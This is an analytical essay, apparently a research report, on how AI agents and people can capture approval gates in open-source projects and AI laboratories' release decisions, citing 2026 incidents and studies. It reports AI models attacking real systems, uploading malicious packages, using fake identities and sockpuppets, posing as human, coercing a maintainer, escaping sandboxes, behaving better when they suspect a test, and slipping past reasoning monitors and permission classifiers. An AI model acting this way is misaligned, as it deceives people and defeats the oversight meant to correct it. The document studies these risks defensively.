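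In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. It described them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual outputs from that run without the rest of the history. Something about being in the middle of the task seems to have distorted how the model interpreted the evidence.

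Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Python incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. At gates where an AI system does the reviewing, the reasoning that leads an agent to take an action may also persuade the reviewer, even if the agent did not plan to deceive anyone.

Anthropic published its analysis of AISI's transcripts on 23 October, the same day as AISI's follow-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI said it was sharing the transcripts with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

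### Whether other models do the same

AISI then built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether the behaviour was limited to one run. In each, the agent started with a summary of earlier failed attempts and could try to attack people outside the exercise, such as open-source maintainers. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't try, they noted the reason given in its written reasoning.

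| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
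| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, such as opening an account. A more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead, which may partly explain why OpenAI's later models did so more often. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports this trend. However, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently with the real internet.

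Anthropic's newer models attacked less often in tests than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. In its September assessment, Anthropic credited changes in training for a decline in biased reasoning across its models. AISI thinks it can't rule out that the newer models simply recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The newer models considered this much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack.

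The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's imitation of the Python incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or less. The two organisations counted different actions, but the gap is so large that a maintainer can't use either figure to estimate how often an agent will try something similar in ordinary use. Mythos 5 performed worst of the Anthropic models compared in both sets of tests.

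### A reputation in two weeks

The AISI agent tried to get malicious code approved without earning trust first. The agent-run account Kai Gritun, by contrast, built a record of contributions that could earn trust. In about two weeks in February 2026, it sent 103 pull requests to 95 projects, and maintainers merged some of them. Nobody has reported finding anything malicious in this work.

That is about seven pull requests a day. At ten hours each, the invented figure used earlier for a good repair, a person would need about six months of full-time work to produce the same output. The work apparently needed little equipment, since TechNadu reports that an email from the account showed signs of an agent running on an ordinary Mac mini.

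TechNadu compares the pattern to the early stage of the xz attack. The comparison holds for speed, but not for the kind of trust involved. Jia Tan spent more than a year working with one maintainer, whereas Kai Gritun averaged about one pull request per project and so had almost no history with any gatekeeper. The correlations between earlier acceptance and merging suggest that a public profile like this might make a new maintainer somewhat more willing to accept the next change, but it would hardly persuade anyone to hand over the right to publish releases.

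Kai Gritun's behaviour also has innocent explanations. A person who wants paid work, or who only wants to see what an agent can do, would benefit from the same record. The case shows that an agent can quickly produce the outward signs of a reputation, but not that anyone used them to get something harmful approved.

Speed also lets an attacker try many gates. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a security researcher, warned in a Reuters interview that agents could greatly increase the scale of attempts like the one Demir stopped. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because one exposed account may lead GitHub or other maintainers to related accounts. This happened in the AISI incident, where GitHub suspended the agent's invented identities.

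### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Agents can also pressure a gatekeeper after a refusal. In February 2026, after Scott Shambaugh turned down an agent at Matplotlib, the agent published a post about him under the name MJ Rathbun. Anthropic describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, but he didn't reverse it.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. But the instructions that shaped the agent's personality encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down when it thought it was right. If the operator's account is true, no person chose the target or the method, but whoever wrote those instructions made an attack like this more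 likely. The account is hard to check, and the operator has an obvious reason to deny responsibility.

The incident had little to do with earned trust, because MJ Rathbun had no standing with Shambaugh to exploit. A public insult is also likely to make a gatekeeper more suspicious of the next request. Still, a volunteer who expects a hostile article after every refusal might start accepting borderline changes to avoid the trouble, much as Hasan's superiors avoided confronting him. The person named may spend days dealing with the consequences of an article that an agent can write in minutes.

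Shambaugh could recognise the attack because the agent made it openly. In the AISI incident, the pressure looked like ordinary disagreement between users, and Demir thought the other accounts were people. He told Reuters that he hadn't thought an AI could lie to real developers.

### How persuasive AI is compared with people

The agents in these cases failed to persuade the people whose decisions mattered, but controlled experiments suggest that AI systems can argue at least as well as people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. Without them,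 it did about as well as a person.

GPT-4's advantage with personal details matters for approval gates because a lot of information about maintainers is public. The AISI agent reviewed its targets' activity on GitHub before writing to them. AI models can also persuade people without personal details. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to steer others towards right or wrong answers in a quiz and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the same job. Claude was more successful than the paid persuaders at both.

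*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which tested the political persuasiveness of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Code reviewers may be especially open to such arguments, because detailed technical explanations are normally a sign of competence. The false accounts that contradicted Demir also gave detailed explanations of why he was wrong.

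All three experiments used models that are now old, so they may understate what current models can do. But a short political debate differs from a decision at an approval gate, because a reviewer can often run the code, ask for an explanation or wait, while the debate participants had no decisive way to test a claim. The experiments lasted minutes and measured opinions or quiz answers, so they don't show whether an AI system is better than a person at building trust over months, or whether such trust would lead a reviewer to check less.

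### What patient deception would need

In these incidents, agents built a public record, put pressure on gatekeepers and invented supporters. None is known to have spent months earning a gatekeeper's trust for a hidden purpose of its own. Jia Tan's campaign ran for 28 months before the backdoor, whereas the AISI agent's run lasted 34.5 hours and the incidents Anthropic analysed involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

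An agent that waited before acting on a plan would need a way to carry the plan from one session to the next. In a crude version of this in the AISI test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and material it had created. Agents in separate runs found and used these. Gooding reports that agents used a shared repository as a message board and took over an account whose access credential another agent had left in public. After GitHub suspended that account, Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human.

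Account reuse is the part of the incident most relevant to slow capture, because it lets one copy of a model take over trust that another copy earned. These accounts were only days old and had little reputation to pass on, but an account with two years of accepted repairs would have far more.

However, the agents didn't have to pass on a goal, because AISI had given them all versions of the same challenge. Each new agent already had a reason to use what the others had left. An agent that inherited an account while working on an unrelated task would have no such reason unless it adopted a new goal after reading the notes, or unless every copy already shared the same hidden aim, as in the treacherous turn scenario. The notes were also public, so any plan in them would be hard to keep secret for long.

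The agents also didn't show much restraint. The AISI agent had one challenge to solve in one run, so it had little reason to wait, like Sobel's enemy with few rounds left. An agent deployed permanently at a company, with its own memory and steadily growing permissions, would have more to gain from waiting.

A patient agent would have to avoid discovery by its operators as well as by the gatekeeper. If an operator has a 1% chance each day of noticing signs of a hidden plan in the agent's notes or reasoning, the chance that the plan stays hidden for 28 months is about one in 5,000. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the plan has a 43% chance of staying hidden that long. Long campaigns are therefore much more feasible where operators rarely read the agent's notes.

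Searches of past logs can't rule out such a plan either. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as the four it had disclosed. In those four, it found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. This is good evidence about those four incidents. But Anthropic started from signs of internet access and looked for serious misbehaviour, so the scan would probably have missed an agent that did only good work while waiting for an opportunity.

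A person can supply the patience that these agents lacked. Someone who wanted to capture a gate could choose the project, keep track of the plan, and have agents write the repairs, answer users' questions and run the sockpuppets. Each agent would need to work for only a few hours, and many wouldn't need to know the purpose, because the repairs would be real and the answers helpful.

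## Release decisions at AI laboratories

An AI company's decision on whether to release a model may be the most valuable approval gate for a patient attacker, because one approval there can lead to the same model running agents whose actions are reviewed at thousands of other gates.

### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI set out its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* and *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, both from April 2025. This section takes Anthropic's procedure from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026.

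| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report, with colleagues' criticism of it |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Internal experts and usually some trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can object | A board committee | Staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

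OpenAI's board committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The board and the Trust must approve a decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create similar risks anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one board member receives it.

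The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a corporate governance body to accept a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The framework lists several internal councils as examples but does not identify the person who would sign off.

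### How a release differs from a merge

An AI company makes only a handful of major release decisions a year, while a maintainer may approve dozens of changes in a week, so approval fatigue is unlikely to make this gate fail. The decision-makers are senior and can order more tests. But they can't inspect a model directly, as a maintainer can read a change, so they rely on summaries of other people's work, much as the payments company relied on the library's maintainer.

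AI laboratories are also under more commercial pressure than most maintainers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but it makes the decision depend partly on judgements about competitors, which outsiders can't easily check and an interested party could easily distort. Requiring the board and the Trust to approve such cases is a sensible response.

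Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

### Claude Opus 4.6 before and after release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and the public record of its review is unusually full. The rules at the time required a written case about the danger of misaligned goals for any model that reached a certain level of skill at AI research. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but acknowledged that ruling out that level of skill was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage and published a version on 10 February.

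METR, the outside evaluator, received an unredacted version of the sabotage risk report on 3 March, when the model was already in public use. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR based its confidence partly on the weeks that had passed without a major incident. Like the maintainer's forty good repairs, those weeks are a track record, and a model waiting for a better opportunity would have produced the same one.

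In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's case, about the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned improvements in response, but the review came three months after the release.

Then, in August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system during a test in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the delay to the company's first search for such incidents, which relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts only while gathering material for METR.

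The people who approved the release in February apparently did not know about the break-in. They might have approved it anyway, since Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation and a configuration error had connected it to the internet. But they needed to weigh evidence of this kind when making the decision.

### Evidence that AI systems prepare

Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, according to the August 2026 Risk Report, which Benzinga (2026) quotes. Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

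Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes code review as one of the protections, so the release decision depends partly on ordinary merge gates inside the company. If reviewers check Claude's code less carefully as its track record grows, a flaw in a testing tool could pass review and distort the evidence that reaches the chief executive.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for testing, but AI clearly does much of the reading. In Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 75 years of full-time work. A company that refused to use AI for this would leave nearly all the transcripts unread, so the realistic choice is how to check the AI's work.

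Anthropic also asked Claude to criticise the Risk Report itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a copy of Mythos 5 got access to internal messages, documents and code, and looked for anything the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too heavily. The review took 24 minutes, and the model began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Such a review is more useful when it finds a fault, because people can check the fault themselves but have to trust the reviewer if it finds nothing.

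Anthropic acknowledges the danger in its policy, writing that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. Analysts should then consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect. Automation bias could make suspect evidence harder to catch, since a busy executive has little reason to ask for the raw transcripts when a system that is usually right provides a polished summary.

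Evidence can also become unreliable without any intent to deceive. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists failures that Anthropic disclosed, including training in which grading affected models' written reasoning. A model trained that way may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful to people checking it for signs of bad intent. In another case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting these failures, but parts of its evidence were weaker than its procedures implied.

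### Models that suspect a test

The person who signs off on a release wants to know how the model will behave in real use, but most of the evidence comes from tests. If the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the results will overstate how well it will behave after release.

Suppose a signer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, where a dangerous model would misbehave in 20% of tempting situations it believed were real and a safe model would never misbehave. If the dangerous model can't recognise tests, it has almost no chance of passing 100 of them, so a clean result practically rules it out. If it instead recognises 96% of tests and always behaves well in those, it would misbehave in only 0.8% of tests and have a 45% chance of passing all 100. A clean result should then lower the signer's estimate only from 10% to about 5%.

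The 96% figure is real and comes from tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The rest of the example is a worst case, because a model can consider that possibility without believing it, and a model with good intentions may also notice that a test is artificial.

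Other results for the same model look reassuring. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but said the model's real-world behaviour was harder to predict because it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did.

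Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain most of the fall from 39% to 3.1%. The 96% figure comes from a different test, so it can't show how much each contributed. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also be harmful in real use. The agent that attacked a real software project in July kept writing that the people involved were simulated.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

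In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. People expected it to be much better at working without human help than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). However, in separate evaluations, it did worse than its predecessor at staying within what it was authorised to do and at reporting its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

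OpenAI's decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of a release gate holding. The model was close to launch and more capable than the one on sale, and OpenAI stopped it because of the company's own tests. OpenAI's loss was limited, though, since it already had a strong model on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. GPT-6.1 Astra also failed visibly, like the careless attacker in the models described earlier rather than the patient one, so the decision is little evidence of whether OpenAI would stop a model that behaved well in every test.

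A release gate can also come too late. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and other targets. The model could therefore reach other organisations' systems before anyone had approved its release.

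OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On the day it confirmed the Astra decision, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. This rule would add a gate during training, well before any decision about release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as a goal that the company cannot yet meet.

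The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If experts lose influence in a reorganisation, the advice that reaches leadership can get weaker even if the formal procedure stays the same.

### What METR could and could not confirm

METR's October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect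 a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the models were safe mostly because they couldn't do enough damage, the argument for safety weakens with each more capable model. In its report, by contrast, Anthropic cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. That experience is relevant because the company trains its models in similar ways, but relying on it also extends trust to a new model that hasn't yet been shown to deserve it.

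The October review was fairly light. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it removed nothing. Access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October, six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company gave up any veto over their published risk analysis.

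Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and it used that right in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

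That is a reasonable motive, and METR could publish its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they might otherwise have checked themselves. Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't act as a check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some of its staff, as METR itself discloses, have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These ties are a fair concern, since evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to give them the benefit of the doubt without intending to. So far METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public, which is some evidence against capture. The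 objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because it can publish its disagreement but can't stop a release.

### Resignations and an arrest

Some of the people closest to these decisions have left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

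David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). Robinson's criticism deserves attention because of his work on the safety reports. Still, people who resign in protest are not typical of staff, and neither departure shows that anybody manipulated a particular decision.

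In the clearest recent allegation against an insider, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The case has no known connection with a release, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its models' parameters, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, a trusted employee was trying to listen to decision-makers, but there is no public evidence of an attempt to influence them.

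Companies have been cautious about promising protection from their own staff. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard had to cover. Its current policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should be able to withstand malicious employees, even those with the highest access, and limit what the chief executive can do alone. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and doesn't commit to meeting it if other developers don't.

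### No public case of capture

No public case shows an outsider, an employee or an AI system slowly and deliberately building trust to get a laboratory to release an unsafe model. The pressures in these cases came from competition, incomplete evidence and tests that models may recognise, all of which can weaken a gate without anybody planning it.

The absence of a known case is weaker evidence here than it would be in open source. Anyone can read the emails in which Collin came to trust Jia Tan, but laboratories argue about releases in private. Under Anthropic's policy, internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the chief executive, the board and the Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish it. An outsider who reads the final report can't tell whether an expert objected and lost the argument, or whether reviewers asked fewer questions about the fifth model in a series than about the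 first.

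## Measured effects of countermeasures

Besides asking the gatekeeper to stay alert, the operator of an approval gate can cut the number of requests, add a second approver, prevent authors from publishing their own work, delay approvals, plant tests or restrict who may contribute. Researchers have measured the effects of only some of these countermeasures, and nearly always against mistakes or sudden attacks rather than against someone who had spent months earning trust.

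### Letting a classifier decide routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode, a defence against capture in which a gatekeeper keeps the role but stops checking, has the most published data. Simple rules first allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which version control can undo. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to an AI reviewer that Anthropic calls a classifier. Its quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags.

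Anthropic's classifier sees only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. The agent's own messages and the output of its tools are hidden so that neither the agent's arguments nor a planted instruction can lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier also has no record of the agent's past work, so an agent can't build trust with it over many sessions.

Most of the error rates in the table come from two Anthropic sources, the original description and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The last row comes from an outside test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026).

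| Test of auto mode | Bad actions it allowed | Acceptable actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 7% | Not measured |
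| Yang and colleagues' maintenance tasks | 54% | 37% |

The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could be from about 8% to 30%. It also reflects a choice to block fewer ordinary actions. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, which would have made the product tiresome to use.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. The classifier can therefore treat an old approval as permission for something new, which is the same mistake that slow capture exploits on a larger scale.

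In Anthropic's direct comparison, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the auto mode classifier. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

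Turan had no measurement of this kind of decline when modelling a tiring reviewer. But the testers already missed five in six dangerous commands near the start, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them good at catching them. They caught a far smaller share than the volunteers in Hossain's experiment, perhaps because half of the requests there were harmful. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

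Yang and colleagues tested harder cases by running Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (Alibaba's coding agent) on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the task's permitted scope, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Claude Code's checker approved 63% of the authorised actions, so it barely distinguished the two groups, and chance could explain the difference.

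The checkers usually lacked the information they needed. In one task, the user asked the agent to clean up old files without saying that only the user's own files counted, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool output stated the rule that the action broke. When the researchers added a statement of scope, the checkers approved between 8% and 26% of such actions, depending on the product, and also blocked fewer authorised ones. Using more capable models as checkers did not consistently improve the results. However, the researchers took the statements from the answer key, and few users would describe their wishes so completely.

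The two sets of results are compatible, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than a routine deletion aimed at the wrong files, and a patient attacker would prefer commands that look routine.

Auto mode causes ordinary users little disruption, since a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way. But users can turn it off, and before it became the default, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A trusted adviser can also persuade a user to request a harmful action explicitly. The classifier never approves a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, but otherwise bases its decisions on the user's wishes.

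People may pay more attention when an agent asks about larger decisions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect preferences about the work, so the figures don't show that people would notice a harmful plan.

### A second approver

Requiring a second approver is the obvious defence against an attacker who becomes a gatekeeper, because the attacker can no longer approve a harmful change alone. SLSA, a standard for protecting software against tampering, requires this at its highest level of source security. Under SLSA's *Source*, every change to a project's protected code needs the agreement of at least two "trusted persons", who are humans the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. If a trusted person wrote the change, another must review it, and if an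 outsider wrote it, two must. Reviewers must approve the final version, so the author can't alter the code afterwards.

An agent isn't a person, so a change from an agent's own account needs two human reviewers unless the organisation exempts it as a "trusted robot". If the agent works through its user's account, as at Bashi AI, the record shows a trusted person as the author and only one other person has to review the change.

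If xz had required a second person to approve each change, Jia Tan could not have merged the backdoor alone. Collin would have had to approve it, but he trusted Jia Tan so much that he proposed a further promotion a few weeks later.

The SLSA standard gives no figure for how many harmful changes a second approver stops, and nobody seems to have measured this for contributors who had earned the reviewers' trust. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, says the standard does not currently address collusion between two trusted people, code that tricks a reviewer, or a reviewer who approves without reading. Trust in a contributor would usually defeat the second-approver rule in one of the last two ways.

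How many bad changes get through depends heavily on whether the approvers relax at the same time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each approver catches 90% of bad changes when looking closely and none otherwise.

| How the approvers check | Bad changes that pass one approver | Bad changes that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| Each examines every change | 10% | 1% |
| Each examines one in five, chosen independently | 82% | 67% |
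| Both examine the same one in five | 82% | 80% |

If both approvers trust the same contributor, they will tend to skim the same changes, so the second approval adds almost nothing and could even do harm. A project that replaces one careful approver with two relaxed ones, each counting on the other, lets through 67% or more of bad changes instead of 10%.

Anthropic's study of paid testers is a rare measurement of how much the mistakes of two checks overlap. Auto mode's classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Using both checks would have raised detection from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. The mistakes of two human reviewers with the same training and the same friend in the project might overlap even more.

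The main drawback of requiring a second approver is the time it takes reviewers, and many small projects have only one maintainer. An attacker might also supply the second approver. Under SLSA, projects should ensure that nobody controls several accounts with review rights, and the CD Foundation, which promotes good software delivery practices, warns about sockpuppet reviewers in its guidance. A project under pressure to find a second reviewer might have welcomed Hans Jansen, the helpful newcomer at xz. Choosing an approver who has never worked with the contributor is safer, and rotating approvers serves a similar purpose.

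### Separating the author from the publisher

Reviewing source code protects users only if the program they receive is built from that code. An author who also publishes the program can send users a version built from code the reviewers never saw.

If a project's build is reproducible, anyone who builds the same source code in the same way gets an identical file, so they can check whether a published file matches its source. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a monitor that rebuilds each changed package and raises an alarm if its hash (a short fingerprint of the file) differs from that of the published file. Verified provenance complements this by having the build service sign a record of the source and instructions it used, so a distributor can reject a file that came from an unexpected source.

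Rebuilding the programs would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the tampering happened before the build. Jia Tan hid the backdoor in the public code, disguised as test files. The altered build script that activated it was only in the release archive, a separate bundle of source code that Jia Tan prepared for distributors. Building twice from that archive would have produced the same backdoored program both times. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) makes this point and suggests making the archive reproducible, having an automated service create it, or building directly from the public repository.

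If distributors had enforced any of these changes, they would have exposed the extra script or forced Jia Tan to put it in the public repository. That would have made discovery more likely but not certain, because Jia Tan could merge there without approval and nobody had questioned the test files. The measures ensure only that users get the public code, whether or not anybody has read it carefully. They also take work, since a project has to remove everything that makes its builds vary, and a verifier has to know which source code to expect.

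Other researchers have tried to detect or block the xz backdoor itself. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that separates the stages of a build. The stage that compiles the program can't use test files, which keeps the backdoor out. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the backdoored release with an earlier one and correctly judged the changes malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini wrote its own summaries and judged the changes harmless. Both papers study an attack that was already famous, so they provide little evidence of how well these methods would work against a new one.

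*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) tested a tool called Lily on 13 open-source projects. Lily runs a changed program on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records its system calls. It raises an alarm if the change causes behaviour that is both new and unusual for that program. It detected 90% of backdoors in individual changes and 83% in whole releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. The researchers think Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, not including the one on xz.

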